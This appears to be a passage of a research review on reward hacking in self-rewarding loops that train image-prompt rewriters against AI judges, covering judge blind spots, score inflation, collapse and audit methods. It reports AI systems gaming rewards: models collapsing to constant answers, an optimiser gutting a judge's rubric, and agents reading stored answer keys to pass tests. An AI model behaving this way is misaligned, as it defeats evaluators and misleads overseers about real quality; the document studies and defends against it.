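| Training reward | 1B model | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B with ArtifactReward |
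|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | – | 0.469 | – |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| GDino | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |

ArtifactReward improved the score in every setting. For the small model trained on HPS, the whole gain came from better realism. Consistency hardly changed, and the score for looks fell from 0.61 to 0.55, probably because the colours became less vivid.

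The table also qualifies the claim of reward hacking. All four original rewards improved the 1B model on WISE, even in realism, despite the artifacts in its pictures. The clearest damage is in the 7B model trained on HPS. Its score for looks rose from 0.55 to 0.65, while realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and consistency from 0.43 to 0.42. The larger model drew better pictures to begin with, so there was more room for them to get worse. Hong and colleagues didn't have people rate the trained models' pictures, and GPT-4o may miss some of the same flaws as the reward models.

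### What image judges overlook

Anatomy is one such blind spot. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) rendered 3D human bodies, half with impossible joint positions, and asked several models which were correct. In a similar test, they asked whether one object was above, below, left or right of another.

| Judge | Anatomy (%) | Position (%) |
|---|---|---|
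| Human evaluator | 78.2 | 99.0 |
| Best fine-tuned model | 57.6 | 91.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 51.6 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.8 | 57.4 |

On anatomy, the models without special training did no better than guessing. Fine-tuning brought the models close to human performance on position but left them about 20 points behind on anatomy. They often rejected bodies in motion, such as a person kicking a football. When asked to estimate joint angles before judging, they gave reasonable angles but judged no better. Newer models may do better, but these all date from 2024, as does the VILA-1.5 model that Yang and colleagues trained.

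If VILA has the same fault, a rewriter could avoid low scores by asking for a still portrait instead of a moving figure. Yang and colleagues' rewrite of the astronaut prompt does add "portrait", but the rewriter could just as plausibly have learned that from the warm-up data.

In the same study, people rated real generated pictures on six qualities and overall. GPT-4o's ratings correlated most closely with theirs on whether the requested objects were present (0.50), and less closely on artifacts (0.35) and style (0.34). But the presence of objects was the quality least related to people's overall ratings, so it seemed to matter least to them.

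*MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports better results for some judges. It tested them on pairs in which one picture was verifiably better. GPT-4o chose the picture without artifacts 97.6% of the time. The aesthetic predictor did so in 92.5% of pairs, excluding ties, compared with 42% in Hong and colleagues' test. The difference is probably due to how the flawed pictures were made. Chen, Du and colleagues blurred good pictures or had a program repaint part of a body badly, whereas the flaws in Hong and colleagues' pairs came from image generation itself. A judge that detects blur may still miss a sixth finger in a well-lit picture.

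Open vision-language models did worse. When LLaVA-1.5-7B expressed a preference, it was right 50.8% of the time about fit to the prompt and 51.6% of the time about artifacts. InternVL-Chat-1.5 was right about fit 75.8% of the time when the better picture came first, but only 34.8% when it came second. A benchmark that always put the better picture first would have made it look like the best judge in the study. The later version, *MJ-Bench* (2025), still finds that small scoring models judge fit and image quality better than open vision-language models do, while the open models are better at judging safety and bias.

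Chen, Du and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with feedback from six of the judges and had people rank the resulting pictures from 1 (best) to 6. For matching the prompt, the pictures from training with HPS had the best average rank, 2.35, and those from training with InternVL had the worst, 3.05. GPT-4o came second at 2.50, although it was less accurate than InternVL on the test pairs (62.5% against 67.6%, excluding ties). Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs therefore did not reliably predict how useful a judge would be in training.

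### What changes when only the words can change

A rewriter controls only the prompt, so it has to exploit the judge through its choice of words. It can use style terms that the judge overrates, lengthen prompts, add attractive content, or settle on one formula for every request. The alignment scale in Yang and colleagues' templates does little to discourage added content, because an image that shows every requested object can get full marks even if it shows others too.

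Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, used GRPO to train rewriters for a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The reward combined the gain in aesthetic score with the CLIP score. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct items in a group. On everyday captions, a rewriter with 0.6 billion parameters scored 1.01 across its rewrites of each prompt, so the rewrites were nearly identical. When asked for a snowman in a yard, it kept producing similar night-time scenes, although the prompt did not mention night.

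On these captions, the CLIP score fell from 0.27 with the raw prompt to 0.24 after training, and PickScore fell from 21.53 to 20.92. Kirstain and colleagues' formula predicts that people would prefer the raw prompt's picture about 65% of the time. The published results leave out the aesthetic score, so it's unclear whether the reward rose as these scores fell. The variety of pictures hardly changed, from 8.60 to 8.76, because the random starting noise still made them differ.

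Shekhawat and colleagues' remedy divides each picture's reward by a measure of how many similar pictures its group contains. This raised the variety of pictures to 13.04 and lowered PickScore by a further 0.12. With a reward that measured only how well pictures matched the text, variety rose from 9.47 to 20.13, but the CLIP score dropped from 0.26 to 0.22. Some of the added variety probably came from pictures that departed from the request.

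For Yang and colleagues' rewriter, the evidence is less direct.

| Effect | What researchers have documented | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Stock style terms | The trained rewriter repeats a few terms heavily | That self-reward increased the repetition |
| Longer prompts | Longer rewrites gain more in aesthetic score | That the judge's errors encouraged length |
| Added content | Single cases, such as extra horses | How often it happens, and whether training made it more common |
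| Less variety | Near-identical rewrites under an outside reward | That self-reward has the same effect |

Comparing the warm-up model's rewrites with those from each later round would settle most of the entries in the last column. More additions in later rounds wouldn't prove reward hacking by themselves, because users may like some of them. People would also have to compare the pictures.

### How a frozen image model limits the damage

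When the image model, Stable Diffusion, is frozen, the rewriter can only obtain pictures that the model would already draw for anyone who typed the same words. Training the rewriter can make some of these pictures more common, but it can't teach the image model to produce stronger colours than any prompt would give, or a texture that happens to raise the judge's score.

These possibilities include bad ones, such as the distorted hands that Stable Diffusion 1.5 already draws. If the judge misses them, training won't discourage the rewriter from using prompts that produce them. The limit also doesn't protect the user's meaning, since the rewriter could replace the astronaut with another subject that scores better. But users can easily see a change of wording and delete an addition such as "horses in background", whereas they can't find and remove the cause of over-saturated colours in a retrained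 image model.

Training the image model itself removes the limit, because the reward can then change how the model draws. In *GARDO* (2025), the reward checked whether a program could read the text in a picture, such as a name on a shopfront. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this reward but lowered image quality. *PAST* (2026) lists distorted structure, lost detail and uniform patterns among the results of such training and calls the problem unresolved. The self-judging image models tested by Huang and colleagues and by Pan, Li and colleagues face this greater risk, although rewarding them for matching the prompt improved their results on outside benchmarks.

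### When the judge changes too

With a frozen judge, the errors stay in the same place while the rewriter moves towards them. In Yang and colleagues' loop, training also changes the judge between rounds. Let $b_t(i)$ be the error of the judge from round $t$ on picture $i$, $p_t$ the distribution of pictures that the rewriter produces in that round, and $Q_t$ their average true quality. The change in average score from one round to the next is then

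$$S_2-S_1=(Q_2-Q_1)+\big(\mathbb{E}_{p_2}[b_1]-\mathbb{E}_{p_1}[b_1]\big)+\mathbb{E}_{p_2}[b_2-b_1]$$

The first term is real improvement. The second is the rewriter's shift towards pictures that the old judge overrates. The last is the change in the judge itself, which is zero if the judge is frozen.

Suppose the average total rises from 10 to 12, but the old judge gives the new pictures 11.2. The new judge therefore scores the same pictures 0.8 points higher than the old one. The remaining 1.2 points combine real improvement with exploitation of the old judge, and separating the two requires human ratings.

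If training raises the judge's scores equally for every picture, the same rewrite still wins, as long as scores stay below the top of the scale. The danger is that training raises scores more for the kinds of pictures the rewriter already produces. For example, if the rewriter writes more fantasy prompts, the next set of evaluations covers more fantasy pictures. If the model also rates its most favourable evaluations highest, training makes high scores for fantasy pictures more likely, and the next round selects even more of them. Nobody has shown this cycle in the image loop, but the method contains all its parts.

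Scores can inflate even when the model's weights don't change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model both edit and grade 23 college application essays over five rounds. Three human annotators graded each version with the same instructions. With GPT-3.5, the model's grades rose while the human grades stalled and then fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving by both measures. With GPT-4, the model's grades were also too high, but the human grades rose in the later rounds.

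A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that received only one essay at a time gave grades close to the human ones. The inflation was also no longer statistically significant when the editor and grader received different amounts of the earlier exchange. The shared conversation therefore seems to have mattered more than the shared weights. Yang and colleagues' judge receives the user's text and the pictures but no record of the rewriting, so it avoids that cause of inflation.

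### Self-rewarded training that improves and then collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and an answer earned a reward if it matched the most common one. With two of the three training sets, the model did as well on new problems as one trained with the correct answers. With the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

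The reward jumped at the same moment, and so did the divergence from the starting model. The model had begun writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. This earns the maximum reward because answers that never vary always agree with the majority. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known correct answers to decide when.

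Later studies found the same pattern in other methods. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes early success followed by collapse across several rewards that models derive from their own outputs, and finds that small training sets prevent it. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse partly to the fact that reinforcing an answer to one problem also changes the answers to others. A rewriter could similarly learn from castle prompts that the word "fantasy" scores well, then add it to requests for kitchens. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), directly maximising the model's certainty ended in collapse, but using certainty only to weight answers relative to one another kept training stable.

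These rewards measure agreement or certainty, which a model can maximise without being right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tests a method closer to Yang and colleagues', in which a language model judges its own answers and is trained on the verdicts with DPO. The judge's approval rose by 0.14 while accuracy stayed flat. When the same procedure rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the judge's approval wasn't inflated. The inflation was therefore caused by using the judge's verdicts as the reward, rather than by DPO or the data.

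The image loop would probably fail less abruptly than the mathematics models did. If the judge began giving every picture the maximum score of 15, all the rewrites would tie. The method discards ties, so training would stop for lack of pairs. Before that point, small remaining biases would decide most of the winners, and the rewrites could drift towards one look without a sudden drop in the averages.

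Yang and colleagues ran two rounds, with a third as a check, which gives such a drift little time to develop. Their results don't show whether it would develop over ten rounds, and neither would thorough testing of the warm-up judge. *SimHack* (2026) found that the starting model alone doesn't predict reward hacking, because reinforcement learning can discover an exploit that was rare at first and quickly make it common.

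## Auditing the loop and making the judge harder to fool

The reward can rise because the pictures are improving or because the model is getting better at exploiting the judge, so a team running the loop needs a second measurement that training can't influence. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* gets one by using school mathematics problems, where a program can compare each final answer with an answer key that is hidden from the judge and never used in training.

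The main experiment uses Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. For each training question, the model writes four answers and trains on its own verdicts about them. The audit compares the model's verdicts with the answer key on 1,319 test questions.

### The judge-truth gap

Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (its false-positive rate), and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The share of all answers that the judge accepts is

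$$p=a(1-m)+(1-a)f$$

The judge-truth gap is this share minus the share that are correct:

$$p-a=(1-a)f-am$$

Before training, $a$ was 0.209, $f$ was 0.651 and $m$ was 0.036. Accepted wrong answers added 0.515 to the gap and rejected correct answers subtracted 0.008, so the gap was 0.507. The judge approved 72% of the answers, but only 21% were correct. After training it approved 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%, so the gap grew to 0.74. The judge was already far too lenient before training, which added a little under a third of the final gap.

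The judge can accept at most 100% of the answers, so the gap can't exceed $1-a$. This limit holds for any judge, but comparing the gap with it shows how many of the model's errors a particular judge lets through.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
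| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The large gaps depend on keeping the model's accuracy artificially low by making it answer in a fixed format with its reasoning switched off. When accuracy was high, there was little or no gap. Chance also affects the results. When Google's Gemma-3-12B both answered and judged, its approval rate rose significantly in only three of five runs. The paper has one author and mostly covers school mathematics, so its findings need independent replication.

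Image models often have low accuracy on hard requests, so a lenient judge could accept many wrong images. In Wu, Wang and colleagues' tests of RePrompt, images generated from raw prompts had objects in the right positions only 18% of the time.

### Larger judges and panels

If a model scores its own answers too leniently, an obvious remedy is to use another judge. The same paper used several judges to score the 4B model's answers from before and after training.

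| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before (%) | Wrong answers accepted, after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging itself | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59 | 83 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, which must all accept | 44 | 55 |

These figures come from one training run. Over three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training. If the judges made independent errors, the panel would have accepted $0.906\times0.568\times0.918$, or 47%, in the run shown. It actually accepted 55%, barely less than the 57% that Llama accepted alone, because all three judges tend to accept the same plausible mistakes.

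Training with the panel's verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that played no part in the reward also rose, from 56% to 85%. Koyama and colleagues' Pomms panel reduced self-preference on a fixed set of captions, but these results suggest that a panel may not stay reliable when used as a training reward.

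### Making the judge answer first

Instructing the judge to solve the problem itself, and to reject the answer if unsure, also failed, as it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate, and to accept the candidate only if the two matched, reduced the false-positive rate to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer accepted in this test of 128 questions. The candidate answer stayed visible throughout.

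A judge that solves a problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solves 93% of these problems when it works as a judge, so the limit is 7%. The 71.9% false-positive rate shows that the earlier instruction did not make the judge solve the problems independently.

The paper also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the candidate answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The stricter reward prevented inflated scores, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

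This success depends on a judge that solves 93% of the problems while the model in training solves about 20%. The benefit would probably be smaller with a narrower gap. In the repeat with Gemma, the judge that solved problems first could also write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge was limited to 256, so the extra room for working may explain part of its success there.

Answering first can widen the gap when the judge is too weak. On programming tasks where each judge picked from 16 candidate programs, it reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, it increased the gap from 0.59 to 0.64 because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

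### Which parts of a picture a program can check

A program can check whether an image meets some kinds of request. An object detector can count horses or test whether a cup is left of a plate, and text-recognition software can compare the lettering on a shopfront with the requested name. If a team keeps these checks out of training, it can use them to measure the judge-truth gap for images. It could count an alignment score of 4 or 5 as acceptance and compare that with the program's result. Beauty has no correct answer to compare against, so people have to check the aesthetics scale.

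The checking program also makes mistakes, and training the rewriter can change how often. If the rewriter starts asking for paintings instead of photographs, a detector trained on photographs may miss more horses. The measured gap would then widen even if the judge were right. People should therefore review a sample of the program's results in each round.

Image judges need such checks because many of them count badly. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired a picture with a true and a false caption and measured how often each judge scored the true one higher. Guessing would score 50%. The last column shows how often each judge agreed with people about which of two pictures was better.

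| Judge | Counting (%) | Position (%) | Human preference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 52.8 | 50.6 | 61.6 |
| HPSv3 | 62.7 | 85.9 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from which HPSv3 was trained | 70.5 | 97.0 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-2B | 60.4 | 91.2 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-2B trained on preferences | 59.0 | 73.2 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-2B trained on preferences and CrossPairs | 71.7 | 92.2 | 66.3 |

Training on human preferences made HPSv3 better at predicting what people like but worse at counting objects and judging their positions. Su and colleagues blame the training pairs, because two pictures made from the same prompt often differ in beauty as well as correctness, and a judge can do well by choosing the prettier one. Yang and colleagues' warm-up also used people's choices between pictures, so VILA may have lost some of the same skills. Running this caption test on VILA before and after the warm-up would show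 whether it lost them.

Su and colleagues' remedy is to train the judge on CrossPairs, pairs of examples with the same picture but different captions. Because the picture is the same, its beauty can't help the judge choose between them. Training on about 37,000 of these pairs, converted from existing datasets, restored the small model's counting and position skills without lowering its preference accuracy. But its score on a separate test of spatial relations fell from 78.9% to 74.5%.

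The improved judge also picked better pictures. When it chose the best of 50 pictures by the image model FLUX.1-Schnell, 78.1% of its choices passed GenEval, compared with 75.7% for the next-best judge. CrossPairs would suit VILA's warm-up because they need no new human ratings.

### A proposal: describe the picture before seeing the prompt

The idea of answering first suggests a change to the alignment scale. The following version is a proposal, with no test results behind it.

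1. VILA receives the picture without the user's prompt and writes down the objects, how many there are, where they are, what they are doing and any legible text.
2. A separate text-only step turns the prompt into neutral questions, such as "What is the astronaut doing?"
3. VILA answers any question that its description left open, still without seeing the prompt.
4. Another text-only step compares these answers with the prompt. The alignment score is the share of requirements that the picture meets.

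For the prompt "Astronaut rides horse", VILA might write that an astronaut stands to the left of a horse. The last step would then mark the riding as missing. The current template gives VILA the user's request for riding along with the picture, which may affect its output.

*POET* (2025) also has the judge write a description first, but it shows the judge the caption beforehand. The prompt-likelihood reward that Huang, Zhang and colleagues used also gives the judge the prompt.

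The proposal wouldn't correct errors of perception. If VILA can't count, its description will contain the wrong number, much as the 1.7-billion-parameter judge wrote wrong programs. Even a neutral question about a saddle implies that there should be one. A team could test the proposal on 200 pictures that people judged to meet every requirement and 200 that they judged to miss one. The proposal would be worth adopting if it accepted fewer of the flawed pictures than the current template did and rejected few of the good ones.

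### Fixed rules that outrank the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes failures in systems that rewrite text prompts for contract review and code assessment. In one prototype, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose with no scores, and the evaluation program filled in a 3 for each missing score. The constant 3s had a lower average error against the reference scores than the original judge's scores (0.92 versus 0.96), so the system promoted the broken prompt.

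The image loop could fail the same way if its software assigned a default score whenever VILA left one out. The software should discard such evaluations and report how many it discarded.

Wahi's remedy relies on fixed rules that limit the size of each change, check the output format and undo changes that lower the measured pass rate. A language model also reviews each change, but it can't approve one that the rules reject. Over about 50 iterations, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals. In six cases the reviewing model had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%.

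The count of 13 overstates what the rules caught because it includes the placeholder incident, which Wahi says only a human noticed. Wahi also reports no comparison with the same system without the rules, so their effect on final quality is unknown.

A program could require an image rewriter to keep every noun and number in the user's prompt, allowing changes of form such as "rides" to "riding". It could also reject prompts longer than the 77 tokens that Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder reads at once, and delete repeated tags, such as those in Yang and colleagues' astronaut rewrite.

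Wahi also recommends canary cases, which no legitimate answer can pass. Some agents in his tests found stored answer keys and scored 47 out of 47, even though one case had an impossible answer. Without access to the answer keys, they scored 68.1%. An image team could pair the astronaut prompt with a picture of an empty kitchen. Any alignment score above 0 would show that the judge or the scoring software had failed.

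### Rubrics learned from human choices

A single overall score can hide which requirement a picture fails. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with up to 20 written rules. Gemini-3-Flash generates possible rules to explain which picture people chose in each of 256 pairs. Qwen3-VL-8B then applies each rule to each picture. A statistical model keeps the rules that best predict the choices and gives each a positive weight. The procedure repeats ten times, with new rules for pairs that the current set ranks wrongly.

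The score of picture $i$ for prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,i)=\sum_{j=1}^{20}w_j\,P(\text{yes}\mid \text{rule}_j,x,i)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of rule $j$, and the probability is the judge's estimate that the picture satisfies the rule. Because every weight is positive, satisfying a rule always raises the score.

On the text-to-image part of the MMRB2 benchmark, which has 1,000 pairs rated by experts, the rules raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B's scores from 26.5% to 62.5%. Most of this increase comes from removing ties. The plain judge often gave both pictures the same score, and if each tie counts as half right, its accuracy was 58.0%. The same model reached 59.4% when it compared the two pictures directly. Compared with these two figures, the rules improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points.

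Their results as a training reward are stronger. Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the rules and, separately, with HPSv3.

| Training reward | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Rules learned from HPSv3's data | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

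Training on HPSv3 lowered both scores on UniGenBench++, a broad test of whether pictures follow their prompts. One prompt asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The model trained on HPSv3 added a person, and its picture still got a high HPSv3 score. The rule-trained model's picture showed only the requested objects.

Thirty people also chose among pictures from four versions of the model. They picked the rule-trained version 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The published margin of error, about 4 points, is calculated as if all 600 choices were independent. The true margin is wider because the choices covered only 20 prompts.

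Rules are practical for Yang and colleagues' loop, though applying 20 rules to its 240,000 pictures would take 4.8 million readings, compared with the 2.16 million written evaluations it uses now. Each reading takes only the probability of a single word, so the loop could still need less computation overall. However, the judge must have the skills to apply the rules. A judge that can't count will misapply a rule about the number of objects, and a rule about distorted anatomy depends on whether the judge can see the distortion, which Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward was tuned to do.

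### Does written reasoning make a better image judge?

Yang and colleagues' template puts the score before the explanation. Wahi tested the opposite order with a judge of code quality, leaving the rubric unchanged, and exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. Four earlier rewordings of the rubric had not beaten the original's 46.3%.

This is promising but thin evidence for reversing the order in VILA's template. The final version agreed with the reference scores on only three more of the 54 codebases than the original did, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

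Studies of visual judges differ on whether reasoning helps. *RefReward-SR* (2026), which scores sharpened versions of low-resolution pictures, found that its judge performed nearly the same without written reasoning. *VR-Thinker* (2025) reports average gains of up to 11.4% for a video judge that reasons. That judge can also examine more frames than its competitors, so the gain can't be attributed to written reasoning alone.

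Su and colleagues tested UnifiedReward-Think, a version of UnifiedReward that reasons at length. It agreed with people on 53.6% of picture pairs, compared with 60.0% for the original, and did worse on average at counting, position and similar skills. The test was unfair to reasoning because the model had learned only to compare two pictures, and Su and colleagues used it to score them one at a time. VILA takes two pictures at once, so a team should test reasoning in that setting before adopting longer evaluations.

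### Slowing the drift

A stronger KL penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones, and in Gao and colleagues' tests it had much the same effect as stopping training early. Kao and colleagues used a small KL penalty (weight 0.01), but when they trained with HPSv3 as the reward, the pictures still got worse as the reward rose.

Early stopping works only if the decision to stop depends on something other than the reward. Kao and colleagues saved and evaluated their model every 25 steps. A team running DPO could likewise save a copy after each of the four epochs and choose among them using the hidden check and human comparisons.

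Freezing the judge for part of training is another way to limit drift. One version keeps a slowly changing copy of the model:

$$\theta_{\text{copy}}\leftarrow\gamma\,\theta_{\text{copy}}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{model}}$$

The original weights still make up 61% of the copy after 500 updates with $\gamma=0.999$, but less than 1% after 50 updates with $\gamma=0.9$.

*PE-OPSD* (2026) used such a copy to guide an image model that was learning to draw well from plain prompts. A setting of 0.999 gave the best results, while 0.9 badly damaged the pictures. A frozen copy did as well at first but reached a lower peak. *It Takes Two* (2026) also found that a slow copy worked best in a text task.

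The best speed for updating the copy varies with the task. In *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (2026), updating the copy once per epoch scored 47.4%, never updating it scored 46.2%, and updating it at every step scored 44.0%. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), which taught a language model to apply its safety training in more languages, a frozen copy gave the best balance, and the fastest updates caused a collapse.

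These studies are only an analogy, because the copy supplied training targets, whereas VILA scores pictures. Their main lesson is that the judge shouldn't change quickly. Yang and colleagues already keep their judge fixed within each round, so the remaining decision is whether to replace it when the round ends. A cautious team would do so only if the new judge agreed with people more often than the old one did on pictures kept out of training. The 0.3-point improvement after the first round wouldn't have been enough to justify a replacement.

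### Checking that successive judges agree

*CREAM* (2024) compares how successive versions of a self-rewarding language model rank the same answers, and relies less on rankings that change. The table shows its average result on five question-answering and mathematics tests with Llama-3.

| Method | Starting model | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, scores from the model's probabilities | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
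| Self-rewarding, scores requested in a prompt | 80.2 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
| CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 |

In the second round, ordinary self-rewarding training got worse on four of the five tests, while CREAM improved on all five. The version that asked the model for scores, as Yang and colleagues do, ended up worse than the starting model. VILA had a warm-up for judging, so it may do better, but the result is another reason to compare requested scores with probabilities.

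In the image loop, the old and new judges could both rank the eight pictures for a prompt. Eight pictures form 28 pairs. If the judges agree on the order of 24 pairs and disagree on four, their rank correlation (Kendall's tau) is $(24-4)/28$, or 0.71. The team could drop prompts with low correlation. This would remove unreliable comparisons but keep any bias that both judges share, such as a preference for fantasy scenes.

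### An audit schedule for a small team

A few people can run the most useful safeguards. Before the warm-up begins, the team should set aside four collections and keep them out of every training stage.

| Held-out collection | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with checkable counts, positions or lettering | 500, with four pictures each | Judge-truth gap |
| Ordinary user prompts | 300 | Human comparisons of old and new rewrites |
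| Picture pairs that people have already compared | 500 | Accuracy of each new judge |
| Prompts with unrelated pictures | 50 | Canary test |

Using the same starting noise in every round makes the pictures easier to compare. With 500 prompts, a 5-point change in the gap is about two standard errors if the change for a single prompt has a standard deviation of 0.5. At 20 seconds each, 300 human comparisons take 100 minutes.

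After each round, the team should plot:

- the share of pictures that the judge accepts, the share that pass the hidden check, and the gap between them
- the false-positive rate, which shows whether the judge is accepting more of the wrong pictures
- the old and new judges' average scores on one fixed set of pictures
- how often people prefer the new rewriter's pictures to the previous version's
- the average length of the rewrites, the share that contain the ten most common added words, and the share that lose part of the request

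People should also look at pictures that the judge accepted and the program rejected, since these will include many of the judge's mistakes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that correcting a language model's wrong labels substantially reduced collapse. It used the correct answers to find those labels, so a team without an answer key has to rely on disagreements between the judge and the program. A random sample is still needed to estimate how common the mistakes are.

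An invented example shows how to read the main figures.

| Stage | Judge accepts (%) | Passes hidden check (%) | Gap (points) | People prefer it to the previous version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 62 | 45 | 17 | – |
| Round one | 70 | 51 | 19 | 58 |
| Round two | 79 | 51 | 28 | 49 |

Round one improved the pictures by both outside measures. In round two, the judge accepted more pictures, but the hidden check showed no improvement and people had no clear preference. The team should stop and keep the rewriter from round one.

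It helps to write down the stopping rules before training. A team might stop when the gap grows by more than 5 points without a gain in human preference, when neither outside measure improves for two rounds in a row, or when a new judge passes a canary case. If the judge gets worse but the rewriter doesn't, the team can restore the old judge and continue.

If the team uses the hidden check to choose between saved models, the check gradually becomes a target, even if no training step uses it. The team should therefore keep another 500 checkable prompts and 300 ordinary ones unopened until it has chosen the final rewriter, then test the rewriter on them once.
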